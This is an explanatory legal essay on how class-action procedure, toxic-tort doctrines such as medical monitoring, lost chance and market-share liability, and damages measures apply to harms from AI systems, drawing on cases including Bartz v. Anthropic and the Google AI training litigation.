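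Plaintiffs may find it easier to join their claims when one piece of software makes the decisions. Derek Mobley said that Workday's hiring software had screened him out because of his age, and in 2025 a federal judge in California let him notify other applicants over 40 that they could join his case. She thought they shared the question of whether the software disadvantaged older applicants. Mobley was using a procedure for age discrimination claims that is easier to satisfy at that stage than Rule 23, but her reasoning could also apply to class actions. It would be weaker for a chatbot that gives each user a different answer, or for a model that the developer updates every few weeks.

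In *Dukes*, the justices also rejected what they called "Trial by Formula." The lower court had planned to decide a sample of the women's claims and apply the average result to everyone. The justices objected because Wal-Mart was entitled to defend its decision about each woman.

In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a class's damages model must measure only the harm caused by the conduct the class is suing over. Cable subscribers near Philadelphia had offered four explanations of how Comcast raised prices illegally, and the trial judge accepted only one as suitable for a class. Their expert had calculated about $876 million in damages from all four together and couldn't separate the damages from each.

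Suppose the finance service costs its users $3 each on average, $2 because it favors banks that pay it a commission and $1 because it makes honest mistakes. If only the favoritism is illegal, an expert who compares users' costs with the best deals on the market will arrive at $3, and the class will fail under *Comcast*. The expert would instead have to estimate what the service would have recommended without the commissions. With access to the software, she might be able to test this directly, which the cable subscribers could not do.

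### Members who were not harmed

Nearly any large class includes some people who were not harmed. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion* that they cannot recover damages, but it didn't decide whether a judge can certify a class that includes them.

The Ninth Circuit is fairly permissive about classes that may include uninjured people. In *Olean Wholesale Grocery Cooperative v. Bumble Bee Foods* (2022), buyers accused the largest American tuna companies of fixing prices. Their economist's model indicated that 94.5 percent of direct buyers had overpaid at least once. The companies' economist replied that the model could not show this for 28 percent of them. The court allowed the class and left the disagreement to a jury. It held that a class may include more than a trivial number of uninjured members, as long as identifying them won't dominate the case.

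Other appeals courts have been stricter. The First Circuit rejected a class of drug buyers in 2018 because about 10 percent had not been harmed, and in 2019 the D.C. Circuit rejected a class of railroad customers in which 12.7 percent had not been harmed. The plaintiffs in both cases lacked a practical way to remove the uninjured members without examining them one by one.

The Supreme Court agreed to settle the question in *Labcorp v. Davis*. Blind patients had sued Labcorp, a medical testing company, over check-in kiosks they couldn't use, and California law entitled each victim to at least $4,000. Labcorp argued that many class members had never wanted to use a kiosk. In June 2025, after hearing arguments, the justices dismissed the case without deciding it. It was unclear whether they were reviewing the right version of the class definition. The dismissal left the appeals courts divided.

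Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting alone, would have held that common questions cannot predominate in a damages class that includes uninjured people. He also worried that oversized classes force companies to settle, and that the companies then pass the cost on to consumers.

He is right that extra members increase the pressure on a defendant. But a strict rule would often require the court to find out who was harmed before deciding whether to hold a trial on that question. The *Olean* approach seems better when there is an easy way to remove uninjured members later. In the three-dollar version, the service's logs might record what each user bought and what else was available that day, and a program could use them to calculate each buyer's loss.

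### Bartz v. Anthropic

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in the US District Court for the Northern District of California in August 2024. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) describes how the company had downloaded pirated books in three rounds. Anthropic took 196,640 files from a collection called Books3 in early 2021, about five million from a pirate library called LibGen that June, and at least two million from another called PiLiMi in July 2022.

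The class claim covered this downloading, not the training. Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated books was not, according to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy*. Every owner in the class therefore had the same complaint about the same few acts of copying. No owner had to show that Claude, Anthropic's model, had repeated her book or reduced its sales.

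Anthropic argued that it would be a nightmare to work out which books it had taken and who owned them. Alsup disagreed for LibGen and PiLiMi because both came with catalogs, which Anthropic had also downloaded. The catalogs listed titles, authors, publishers, many books' ISBNs (the numbers publishers use to identify each edition) and a "hash" for each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Comparing the hash of Anthropic's copy with the one in the catalog shows whether the company received exactly the listed file.

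Some catalog entries described the wrong book, and Anthropic's expert pointed to ten LibGen files, out of five million, that contained no book. But when asked whether errors affected more than 1 percent of the catalog, he didn't give an estimate. Alsup held this against Anthropic because the company had all the files and could have checked.

Anthropic also had business reasons to identify its books. It wanted to remove duplicates, because a model that trains on several copies of a text is more likely to memorize it. It also wanted to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted text, which meant comparing their output with known works. A company that takes these precautions usually creates records that plaintiffs can use.

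Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3 because it had no catalog. Its files were identified only by their names, some as vague as "math," and another 3,750 or so contained only part of a book. Without an ISBN, even a correct title and author could match several editions with different copyrights. An author whose book appeared only in Books3 had suffered the same kind of piracy as the class members but could not join them, because Books3 had worse records. Alsup also refused a class for books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, because he had already found the scanning and the training lawful and the evidence about other uses was too vague.

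Ownership was harder because an author often gives a publisher the exclusive right to print a book in return for royalties, and either may then be able to sue. Alsup allowed one recovery per book and required anyone who claimed it to notify everyone else with an interest in the book. He expected few disputes because authors and publishers do business together, citing his fifty years of experience. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) criticized him for glossing over how hard it can be to determine who owns a book's copyright. The criticism was fair for old or obscure books, though he reduced the problem by limiting the class to books with a timely copyright registration and either an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent.

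Registration also entitled every member to statutory damages, so nobody had to prove her own loss. Anthropic objected that the maximum of $150,000 for each of five million books, or $750 billion in total, would be ruinous. Alsup replied that Ninth Circuit precedent did not let him refuse a class on the ground that the potential damages were enormous. He reasoned that otherwise a company could escape liability by copying more.

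### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class, but the two sides settled in August 2025, before the court ruled. Alsup gave preliminary approval that September and has since retired, according to AP (2026). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

The settlement covers 482,460 books, about 7 percent of the seven million files. Many files were duplicates, and many other books had no ISBN or weren't registered in time. The Association of American Publishers' *Reminder on Class Eligibility Requirements in Bartz v. Anthropic AI case* had warned that the criteria would exclude most of the seven million. Alsup had made the class manageable partly by leaving out the people with the most difficult claims. People who asked the judge to add their books were unsuccessful. They can still sue Anthropic themselves, but an author who didn't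 register in time generally can't get statutory damages and may find that a suit isn't worth the cost.

Each book on the list is worth about $3,000 before fees and expenses. The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees, then reduced their request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín called even the lower figure a windfall in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She awarded $101.6 million, or 6.8 percent of the fund. To reach that figure, she took the value of the lawyers' time at normal rates, about $27.1 million, and multiplied it by 3.75 to reward them for the risk and the result. After fees and expenses, about $2,850 is left for each listed book, which authors and publishers must divide.

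Claimants had come forward for 91.3 percent of the books by April 2026, an unusually high rate for a class action. The administrator had names and addresses from publishers, writers' groups and the Copyright Office, and $3,000 was enough to motivate people to file a claim. If ten million users had each lost $3, the administrator would not have such contact details, and the sum would be too small to motivate people to file.

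Only 350 owners, with 1,802 books between them, opted out on time. The judge refused most late requests, including one that an entertainment lawyer sent more than four months after the deadline. She made an exception for an author in Mexico who had suffered a stroke and couldn't read the English notice, and for the author's nephew and co-author.

Some authors who left the class are now suing separately, but Anthropic says that copyright law's three-year time limit bars their amended claims (Law360, *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*). Suing many companies at once isn't an easy alternative. A group of writers including the journalist John Carreyrou tried to sue six AI companies together, and a judge told them to bring separate cases (Law360, *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*).

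Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, subject to its duty to preserve evidence. It told the court that it had not trained any commercially released model on either library. In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They kept any claims about its models' outputs and about its conduct from August 25, 2025 onward. Several appeals are pending, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), which could delay the payments.

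### The case against Google's AI training

Authors and artists who sued Google over AI training in 2023 have struggled to define their class. Their original definition covered people whose copyrights Google had infringed by training its models. In April 2025 Judge Eumi Lee struck out that definition because it created a "fail-safe" class, which people belong to only if they win. If a jury found that Google had infringed nobody's copyright, the class would have no members, so the verdict would bind no one and every author could sue again.

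Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee strikes fail-safe class allegations v. Google in AI lawsuit* quotes Lee's suggested fix, a class of everyone in the United States who owned a copyright in a work that Google used for training. A court can determine who belongs to that class without first deciding whether the use was illegal.

The plaintiffs then proposed a more complicated arrangement in their *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025), with one class of book owners, another of image owners, and three subclasses of books based on where Google got them. Google accused them of "class-litigation-by-ambush," according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Asks to Strike Class Allegations from AI Copyright Suit* (2025). Shortly before the certification hearing in February 2026, Lee ordered the plaintiffs to say exactly which classes they wanted, and she was still asking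 at the hearing.

Google's lawyer, David Kramer, argued that nobody could tell which works the class covered, because Google did not keep lists of the individual works it used. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Lesley Weaver, found that hard to believe of a company trying to improve its models. "They are keeping track of what is in the recipe," she said, according to Courthouse News Service's *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026).

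She wanted more discovery to identify the training sets. But the court has put discovery on hold while certification is undecided, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*. The plaintiffs may therefore need a certified class before they can get the information from Google that they need to show a class is workable.

In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let workers use an average from a sample to show how long they spent putting on protective gear, because their employer, a meat company, had not recorded the time. Sampling wouldn't solve the problem here because, although an average can reasonably estimate one worker's time, a sample of Google's training data can't show whether the full dataset contains a particular novel. The plaintiffs need the data itself, or a program that can search it for known books, as the authors' expert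 did with Anthropic's files.

Licenses can also make it harder to join authors' claims in one class action. People who upload material to Google's services license it to Google for various uses, which Google says include developing its products. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reported that these licenses were central to the hearing. Lee said the language "set me on my heels" when she read it. If the terms do permit AI training, authors who uploaded their books may have no claim, while those whose books Google found elsewhere still do.

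This may be less of an obstacle than Google suggests. If thousands of people accepted the same terms, the meaning of those terms is a common question, and Lee could put the uploaders in a subclass. She would have more trouble if the terms varied between services and over time, or if nobody could tell which copy of a book Google had trained on.

Kramer also pointed to problems with individual plaintiffs. He said the illustrator Hope Larson had admitted in a deposition that she did not own the copyright in one of her titles. Anthropic had made similar arguments about ownership in its own case, but there the court could match each book to a registration, and the settlement divides one payment per book among that book's owners. The Google case also includes photographs and drawings, which have no equivalent of the ISBN.

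Lee had still not ruled on certification in October 2026. Publishers had already tried to join the case, and in September seven textbook authors asked to lead their own subclass. According to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026), Google replied that textbooks only confirm that ownership, licensing and damages must be proved work by work. A hearing on the textbook authors' request is scheduled for January 6, 2027.

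### The Google cookie ruling

The cookie case did not involve AI, but it shows that a court can refuse to certify a class when nobody can identify its members. In 2012, internet users accused Google of getting around the privacy settings in Safari and Internet Explorer to place tracking cookies on their computers. Google denied it. On August 27, 2026, Judge Joshua Wolson in Delaware refused to certify a class, according to Mayer Brown (2026), the law firm that represented Google.

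Google had destroyed encryption keys that the plaintiffs thought would have helped identify the people it tracked. But the plaintiffs had not shown that the keys would have done so reliably, according to Law360's *Google Beats Cert. Bid Over User Tracking In Safari Browser*. Each side accused the other of destroying evidence, and Wolson rejected both accusations. He also found no basis for an order about Google's future conduct, according to Mealey's *Class Certification, Sanction Motions Denied In 14-Year-Long Case Against Google* (2026).

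The court's location may have mattered. Delaware is in the Third Circuit, which requires plaintiffs in a damages class to have a reliable and practical way to identify members. The Ninth Circuit has no such separate requirement, although a California judge can consider the same problem when deciding whether a class is manageable. The Third Circuit's rule protects defendants from paying people who merely say they visited a website years ago. But people can seldom prove they were tracked without the tracker's records, so a company that deletes those records early may be safer than one that keeps them.

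Account records helped a different group of Google users sue as a class. In 2025 a California jury awarded $425 million to about 98 million people whose data Google had collected even though they had turned off a tracking setting in their Google accounts. But Chrome users with a similar complaint could not sue as a class because the judge thought she would have to ask what each of them had understood and agreed to. They are now pursuing their claims individually, according to Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims*.

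### Arbitration clauses

Many companies avoid class actions by contract. Their terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time, and to give up the right to join a class. OpenAI's 2023 consumer terms, for example, contained both conditions.

Courts usually enforce arbitration clauses that bar class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it advertised as free. California law would have let them sue as a class despite their contract, but the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides that law. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced a class waiver even though proving the claim would have cost a merchant far more than it could win.

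Customers sometimes respond by filing thousands of arbitrations at once, because the company often has to pay a fee for each. In 2020 Alsup ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 of its couriers, and the fees alone came to more than $9 million. This works only when a law firm can sign up each person and each claim is worth more than the effort, so it would not work for claims of $3.

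An arbitration clause generally binds only people who agreed to it. Anthropic could copy Bartz's books whether or not she was a customer, and a patient whose hospital gave her records to an AI developer may never have seen the developer's terms. But users of the finance service would have accepted its terms when they signed up. These clauses therefore leave developers more exposed to class actions by strangers than by customers, even when the customers suffer more harm.

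### Which AI harms fit a class?

Harm from collecting data suits a class action much better than harm from a model's output. The developer copies millions of works in much the same way, and the copying injures each owner. The law professors Nguyen and Porter expect claims about output to be harder to certify because they more often require individual proof. Research on memorization supports this view. A model may be able to reproduce only a few of the books it trained on, so a class of every author in its training data would consist mostly of people whose work it can't reproduce.

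Whether people can form a class also depends on where the data came from. If a hospital gives a developer its patients' files, the hospital knows who the patients are, and the transfer is the same act for all of them. If the developer instead collects posts about people's illnesses from across the web, many authors will be anonymous and nobody will have a list of them. The second group may be larger and more vulnerable, but it is much less likely to become a class.

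Harms from software that applies the same rule to everyone are also good candidates for a class action, especially if the software's logs allow an expert to calculate each person's loss. The users in the three-dollar version would therefore have a reasonable chance of certification if they had not signed away their right to sue together. Their case would depend on the company keeping its logs, which it may have no legal duty to do until someone threatens to sue.

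## How has tort law dealt with exposure, lost chances and unidentifiable causes?

Even plaintiffs with a certified class and an obvious injury lose at trial if they can't prove the defendant caused the injury. American courts faced this problem long before AI, in cases about asbestos, polluted wells, late cancer diagnoses and a drug that harmed patients' daughters. In some of these cases, judges let people recover the cost of medical checkups, damages for fear, or part of the value of a lost chance to survive. In the drug case, they divided the damages among manufacturers by market share.

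### The more-likely-than-not rule

Proving that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm is usually easy after a car crash but hard for a disease with several possible causes. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), Justice Stein quoted a judge in a nuclear fallout case, who explained that when scientists say radiation causes cancer, they mean that a population exposed to a certain dose will have more cancer than it otherwise would. They usually can't tell which patients' cancers were caused by the radiation.

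They can estimate the probability that the exposure caused a given case:

probability of causation = (cases with exposure − background cases) ÷ cases with exposure

Suppose a town would normally have 100 cases of a disease, the background cases, but has 140 after a company pollutes its water. The probability that the pollution caused any given patient's disease is 40 ÷ 140, or 29 percent. Because that is below 50 percent, every patient loses and the company pays nothing for the 40 extra cases. With 220 cases, the probability is 120 ÷ 220, or 55 percent. If jurors accept that figure as proof, the company may have to pay for all 220, including the 100 it didn't cause.

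| Cases with exposure | Extra cases | Probability of causation | Cases the company pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 40 | 29% | 0 |
| 199 | 99 | 49.7% | 0 |
| 201 | 101 | 50.2% | 201 |
| 220 | 120 | 55% | 220 |

Plaintiffs can show that an exposure probably caused their illness if it more than doubles the number of cases. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit required families who blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, to show that it had more than doubled the risk. This threshold creates odd incentives. If 100 cases would occur anyway, a company that causes 101 more could face 201 claims, but it can avoid them all by preventing two cases. Preventing any of the other 99 would save it nothing more in damages.

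More detailed data can change who wins. If 35 of the 140 patients are under 40, an age group that would normally have only 10 cases, their probability of causation is 25 ÷ 35, or 71 percent, so they can win. The other 105 patients come from a group that would normally have 90 cases, so their probability is 15 ÷ 105, or 14 percent, and they lose.

The formula also misses people whom an exposure makes ill sooner. If pollution gives someone a cancer at 50 that she would otherwise have had at 60, she loses ten healthy years, but the lifetime total of cases doesn't change.

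A court could avoid the threshold by awarding each of the 140 patients 29 percent of her loss. The company would then pay for the equivalent of 40 cases, the number it caused. But the 40 people it made ill would receive less than a third of their losses, and the other 100 would receive money for a disease it didn't cause. American courts have generally not divided damages this way when the patient might have developed the disease anyway.

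### Paying for medical checkups

Someone who has breathed asbestos may never get cancer, but her doctor may want to test her for it regularly. In a medical monitoring claim, she asks the company responsible to pay for the tests. She has to prove that the exposure created a need for the tests, but she doesn't have to prove what caused a disease, because she doesn't have one.

The leading decision against such claims is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a railroad pipefitter, had worked with asbestos insulation for about an hour a day for three years. The railroad admitted negligence. Buckley's experts estimated that the asbestos had added 1 to 5 percentage points to his risk of death from cancer or another asbestos disease, but he had no symptoms. He wanted damages for his fear and $34,200 for checkups, at $950 a year for 36 years.

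He lost both claims. Seven justices held that the federal law on railroad injuries did not entitle a worker without symptoms to a lump sum for medical monitoring. They left open whether the law might allow a more limited remedy. Because they were interpreting a federal statute, state courts could still allow claims for monitoring under their own tort law.

In *Ayers*, a New Jersey jury awarded 339 residents $8.2 million, about $24,000 each, for annual checkups after Jackson Township's landfill polluted their wells. The state supreme court upheld that award because a doctor can recommend a test without knowing the exact risk, and the test has a price. It refused to compensate the residents for the increased risk itself, which their expert couldn't quantify. For future cases, it called for a court-supervised fund, according to Harden (1989), in *Remedies*.

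California followed in a case about a tire factory's waste. Justice Baxter (1993), in *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co*, told courts to consider five factors:

- how much of the chemical the person took in
- how toxic it is
- how much it raised her risk of disease
- how serious the disease is
- whether early detection would help

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2009) allowed a similar claim in *Donovan v. Philip Morris*. Marlboro smokers without cancer wanted the company to provide a program of lung scans. The court pointed out that a pedestrian hit by a careless driver can recover the cost of tests for internal injuries, even if the tests find none. But it required the smokers to prove that the cigarettes had at least changed their cells in a way that substantially raised their risk. It left open whether someone could sue after a dangerous exposure that had caused no such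 change. *Tort Law* (2010), a Harvard Law Review comment on the case, observed that medical advances had blurred the line between being ill and being at risk.

But a Boston jury rejected the smokers' claim in February 2016, and a lawyer for Philip Morris said the company had won similar trials in Louisiana and West Virginia, according to Insurance Journal (2016). The jurors decided that Marlboros were not defective, according to a torts blog post by GWC (2016), *Philip Morris wins in medical monitoring case in Massachusetts*. A monitoring claim makes it easier to show an injury, but the plaintiff still has to show that the defendant did something wrong.

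States remain divided over medical monitoring claims. Bryant (2006), in *Two Recent Decisions Advance Post-Buckley Trend Rejecting Medical Monitoring*, saw courts turning against these claims after *Metro-North*, and New York's highest court later rejected one by smokers. In a 2023 case about industrial chemicals in drinking water, the New Hampshire Supreme Court refused to allow monitoring claims by people without a present physical injury. A year earlier, Vermont's legislature had passed a law that lets people sue the owners of large facilities for monitoring costs after exposure to a toxic substance, before they fall ill.

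### Floods of claims, scarce funds and windfalls

The justices in *Metro-North* worried about how many people might sue. By one estimate, 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. If all of them had won what Buckley asked for, the bill would have exceeded $700 billion, though most would never have qualified. Baxter answered the same objection by arguing that the five factors are hard to satisfy and that defendants pay only for tests beyond those everyone should have anyway.

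The justices also feared that payments to healthy people would use up money that sick people needed, which is a serious concern when a company can't pay everyone. A group of asbestos manufacturers had settled injury claims for about $12,500 on average, so Buckley wanted almost three times what a typical injured claimant received. Courts that allow monitoring claims reply that early treatment can save both lives and money. That argument is stronger for a cheap, accurate test than for an expensive one that rarely finds anything.

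Finally, a lump sum can be a windfall. Buckley could have spent the money on something else, or his insurer might have paid for the checkups. This is a good objection to lump sums, but a weak one to a fund that pays only for tests people actually have, because people who never fall ill receive only the tests and don't profit.

### Identity monitoring after a model leaks personal data

Suppose a chatbot reveals people's Social Security numbers from its training data. The closest equivalent to a medical checkup is a service that watches for loans and accounts strangers open in their names. The victims would have to show whose numbers the chatbot revealed, which probably requires its logs. A number that is in the training data but hasn't been revealed resembles an exposure that hasn't changed anyone's cells, and Massachusetts courts have not decided whether such an exposure is enough. In federal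 court, the victims would also have to meet the standing rules for stolen data.

Many people would have trouble showing that the leak made much difference. If earlier breaches have exposed a woman's number several times, one more leak may add little to her risk, and she may already have free monitoring. Buckley had a similar problem, because one of his experts couldn't rule out that a smoker like him would benefit from regular chest X-rays even without the asbestos.

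Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. In the rare-loss version of the finance service, monitoring all ten million users at $20 each would cost the developer $200 million and prevent at most $30 million in thefts. But suppose the developer learns from its logs that the flaw exposed only 1,000 users, who will suffer all 100 thefts. Each now faces a 10 percent risk, and monitoring them costs $20,000. A court could reasonably order monitoring for those 1,000 users but refuse to order it for all ten million. It should also ask whether resetting passwords would work as well for less.

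These claims may suit a class action better than medical monitoring claims. In a later pollution case, an appeals court found that individual issues "clearly predominate" among people seeking medical monitoring, and the Supreme Court of California upheld that result in 2003. Residents had taken in different amounts of the chemicals and might need different tests. People whose Social Security numbers a model leaked could all use the same monitoring service, although their risk before the leak would still vary.

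### Fear of a harm that may never come

The four plaintiffs in *Potter* lived beside a landfill near Salinas, California, where Firestone had sent toxic liquid waste after promising not to. They found carcinogens in their well water, and a trial judge awarded them $800,000 for their fear of cancer.

The California Supreme Court held that people without a physical injury generally can't recover for fear of cancer unless they know, from reliable scientific opinion, that they will more likely than not get it. Baxter admitted that someone with a 20 or 30 percent chance could reasonably be afraid. But he thought the number of possible claims made a strict limit necessary, since everyone takes in some carcinogens. Awards for fear could also make insurance unaffordable, discourage companies from selling useful drugs and leave less money for people who do fall ill. Without a fixed threshold, one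 jury might award damages for a 2 percent risk and another might refuse.

The court made an exception for companies that act with malice, which includes consciously disregarding people's safety. In 1977 Firestone's plant engineer wrote a memo on how to dispose of the waste properly, but a manager sent to make the plant more profitable abandoned the policy because it cost too much. Victims of such conduct don't have to show that cancer is likely, only that their fear is serious, genuine and reasonable.

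Users in the rare-loss version could never meet the 50 percent threshold. They would need something like the Firestone memo, such as a security report that executives read and ignored to avoid delaying a release. Even then, a court might decide that a 1-in-100,000 risk doesn't justify serious fear, or that the California rule applies to disease but not to theft. The 1,000 users with a 10 percent risk would have a better argument. The malice exception may discourage companies from writing frank reports about risk, but it also gives a company that has such a report a strong reason to act on it.

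### Losing a chance

Kimiyoshi Matsuyama complained to his doctor, Neil Birnbaum, about heartburn in 1995 and returned several times over the next four years with stomach pain. Birnbaum didn't order the tests that would have detected stomach cancer until May 1999. Matsuyama died that October. A jury found that Matsuyama had a 37.5 percent chance of survival when Birnbaum was first negligent.

Under the usual rule, Matsuyama's family would get nothing for his death, because he would probably have died even with good care. If his chance of survival had been 51 percent, they could have recovered full damages. Chief Justice Marshall, in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), avoided this result by treating the lost chance as the injury. The family still had to prove that Birnbaum more likely than not reduced Matsuyama's chance, but not that he caused the death. The jury valued the death at $875,000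 and awarded 37.5 percent of that, or $328,125.

Massachusetts jurors consider a loss-of-chance claim only if they find that the doctor was negligent but did not cause the death itself, according to *Loss of Chance*, the state's model jury instruction. This rule prevents a family from collecting twice.

Most courts that use this method multiply the full damages by the drop in the patient's chance of survival. This slightly underpays families when some patients survive the mistake. Suppose a late diagnosis reduces the survival rate from 40 to 15 percent. Among 100 patients, deaths rise from 60 to 85. Paying each of the 85 families a quarter of the full damages adds up to full damages for about 21 deaths, but the delay caused 25. The formula for probability of causation gives the right share, 25 ÷ 85, or 29 percent.

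Marshall limited the decision to medical malpractice. Doctors have good survival statistics, and they promise to do what they can to improve a patient's chances. Many of their patients start with less than an even chance, so the usual rule would excuse a lot of negligence. Doctors are also better placed than patients to prevent mistakes.

An AI tool that misses tumors fits this reasoning quite well. The hospital could keep the scan, and an independent radiologist could check whether a competent reader would have seen the tumor. Survival rates for each stage of cancer could then show how much the delay reduced the patient's chance of survival. The main legal difficulty would be suing the developer. The hospital has promised to care for the patient, but a court might not extend a malpractice rule to a software company that had no direct dealings with her.

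An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring program has also lost a chance. If 20 equally good candidates were competing for one job, that chance might be worth 5 percent of the earnings she missed. But hiring has no equivalent of cancer survival tables, and courts that limit the doctrine to medicine wouldn't let her use it.

### When nobody knows which company caused the harm

Doctors once prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. Years later, some daughters of the women who took it developed cancer. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and by then few daughters could find out which one had made their mothers' pills.

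In an earlier California case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired in the same direction and one had hit a man in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court made each hunter prove that he hadn't done it, and both were liable when neither could. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Justice Mosk (1980) thought it would be unfair to apply this rule directly to five of 200 drug companies, because possibly none of the five had made the pills.

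He created a different rule. If the plaintiff sues companies that together made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each pays damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proves that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took. A company with 30 percent of the market would pay $300,000 of a $1 million award. The plaintiff would usually have been harmed by another company's pills, but over many cases the company's payments would roughly match the harm it did.

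Justice Frank Richardson objected in dissent that this made companies pay when they very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. He also pointed out that the majority hadn't said how large a "substantial" share was, and that companies within reach of California's courts might have to pay for those that weren't. The California Supreme Court fixed this last problem in 1988 by holding that each company owes only its own share, even if the plaintiff can't recover everything. New York went further than *Sindell* the following year. A DES manufacturer there had to pay its share even if it could prove that it hadn't made the plaintiff's pills, because its payments were supposed to reflect the risk it had created for the public as a whole.

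Suppose fraud rises because criminals are using AI to imitate people's voices, and nobody can tell which company's model produced a particular call. Market-share liability would be a poor fit because, although all DES had the same formula, one voice model may block attempts to copy a stranger's voice while another allows anyone to do it. The company with the safer model might have most of the customers even though its model was used in very little of the fraud.

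Charging by market share would also weaken the incentive to make models safer. Suppose two companies have equal market shares and criminals use each company's model in 90 frauds, so each company pays for 90. If one adds safeguards that cut its number to 10, the total falls from 180 to 100 and each company pays for 50. The first company prevents 80 frauds but saves the cost of only 40, and its rival saves the same amount by doing nothing. A court could instead estimate how often criminals use each model, perhaps from a sample of calls whose source investigators can identify. That would preserve the incentive if the sample was reliable.

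Voice fraud existed before AI, so victims would also struggle to prove that AI caused their losses, and market shares don't solve that problem. If there would have been 100 frauds without AI and there are 140 with it, the chance that AI caused a given one is 29 percent. If one company's model accounts for 30 percent of the extra frauds, the chance that it caused a particular victim's loss is about 9 percent. *Sindell* deals with uncertainty about who made a product. It assumes that the plaintiff can prove that the product harmed her, and that the companies did something wrong by selling it.

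### Is an AI system enough like a toxic chemical?

Plaintiffs in the strongest toxic-exposure cases had epidemiological studies comparing disease rates in exposed and unexposed people, and they could often estimate the dose. Some had a signature disease, which rarely has another cause, such as mesothelioma from asbestos. If a town would normally have two cases of such a disease and has 40, the probability of causation is 95 percent, and the more-likely-than-not rule works well.

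Few AI harms have such a signature, since people suffered fraud, depression and missed diagnoses long before chatbots. The dose is also hard to define, because an hour of help with a spreadsheet isn't comparable to an hour with a chatbot that encourages a delusion. Unlike asbestos fibers, which stay the same for decades, a model may change several times before researchers finish a study.

But AI developers can collect some evidence that was never available for chemicals. Nobody can ethically expose a random group of people to asbestos, while software companies routinely give a new feature to a random group of users first. If a million users with the feature suffer 140 frauds and a million without it suffer 100, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1 percent of the time. That is good evidence that the feature causes fraud, but the probability that it caused any one victim's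 fraud is still only about 29 percent, too low to win that victim's case.

Individual evidence may also be better. A developer that has kept an old version of a model can rerun a user's original input, or change one thing and compare the answers. In *Potter*, the mixture of chemicals in the wells matched Firestone's waste so closely that the trial judge called it a virtual "fingerprint." A watermark, a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output, could similarly help trace an AI-generated voice to its source, but criminals would have a reason to remove it or to use a model without one.

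A developer that expects lawsuits may prefer not to collect this evidence. Courts have sometimes put the burden of proof on a defendant whose own failure left the plaintiff without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Mosk discussed in *Sindell*, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool. The law required either a lifeguard or a warning sign, and the hotel had provided neither. A lifeguard might have saved them, and would at least have seen what happened. The California Supreme Court therefore made the hotel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths. Someone harmed by an AI system could make a similar argument against a developer that failed to keep logs, especially if a law required them.

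## How can a court put a price on a harm that is small, spread out or hard to measure?

In 2025, lawyers for 98 million Google users told a California jury that Google owed the users $31.15 billion for collecting their data after they turned off a tracking setting. The jury awarded $425.7 million, or about $4.34 each. The lawyers then asked the judge to award Google's profits, which they put at $2.36 billion, but he refused. The highest of these three figures for the same conduct is 73 times the lowest.

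When a harm has no market price, the law offers several ways to set a monetary value on it, and they often give very different answers.

### Five measures

| Measure | What the defendant pays | Must each person prove a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Proven loss | What the plaintiff lost | Yes, though one formula may cover a class |
| Lost license fee | A fair price for permission | No lost sales, but evidence of the price |
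| Defendant's profits | What it gained from the violation | No, but the plaintiff must link the gain to the violation |
| Statutory damages | A sum or range fixed by law | No, apart from the injury needed for standing |
| Nominal damages | Usually $1 | No |

In the three-dollar version of the finance service, users lost $30 million. Suppose the service recommended bad deals because banks paid it a commission of $1 per user. Its profits would be $10 million, so giving them up would cost it only a third of what users lost. If the commission were $5, its profits would be $50 million, and it would still have $20 million left after compensating users for their losses. Making a company give up its profits is therefore a better deterrent than compensation when the company gains more than its victims lose, but a poor one when it does a lot of damage for little gain.

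A license fee is a natural way to price the use of training data because developers already buy some of it. Meta's head of generative AI once discussed spending up to $100 million on book licenses, according to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025). If that budget had covered 100,000 books, the average fee would have been $1,000 per book.

But the thirteen authors in that case couldn't use the lost fee to show that Meta's copying was illegal. A judge deciding whether copying is fair use asks whether it harms the market for the original, and Judge Vince Chhabria refused to count the fee Meta hadn't paid for training as market harm. Every owner who sues over unlicensed copying has missed out on a fee for it, so counting that fee would let every owner show market harm. Once a court has found the copying illegal, the reasoning is no longer circular, and the missing fee is an ordinary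 way to measure the loss.

Nominal damages in one person's case hardly deter anyone, but $1 for each of 98 million people would total $98 million. The jury in the Google case declined to award nominal damages.

### Why the Google users didn't get the profits
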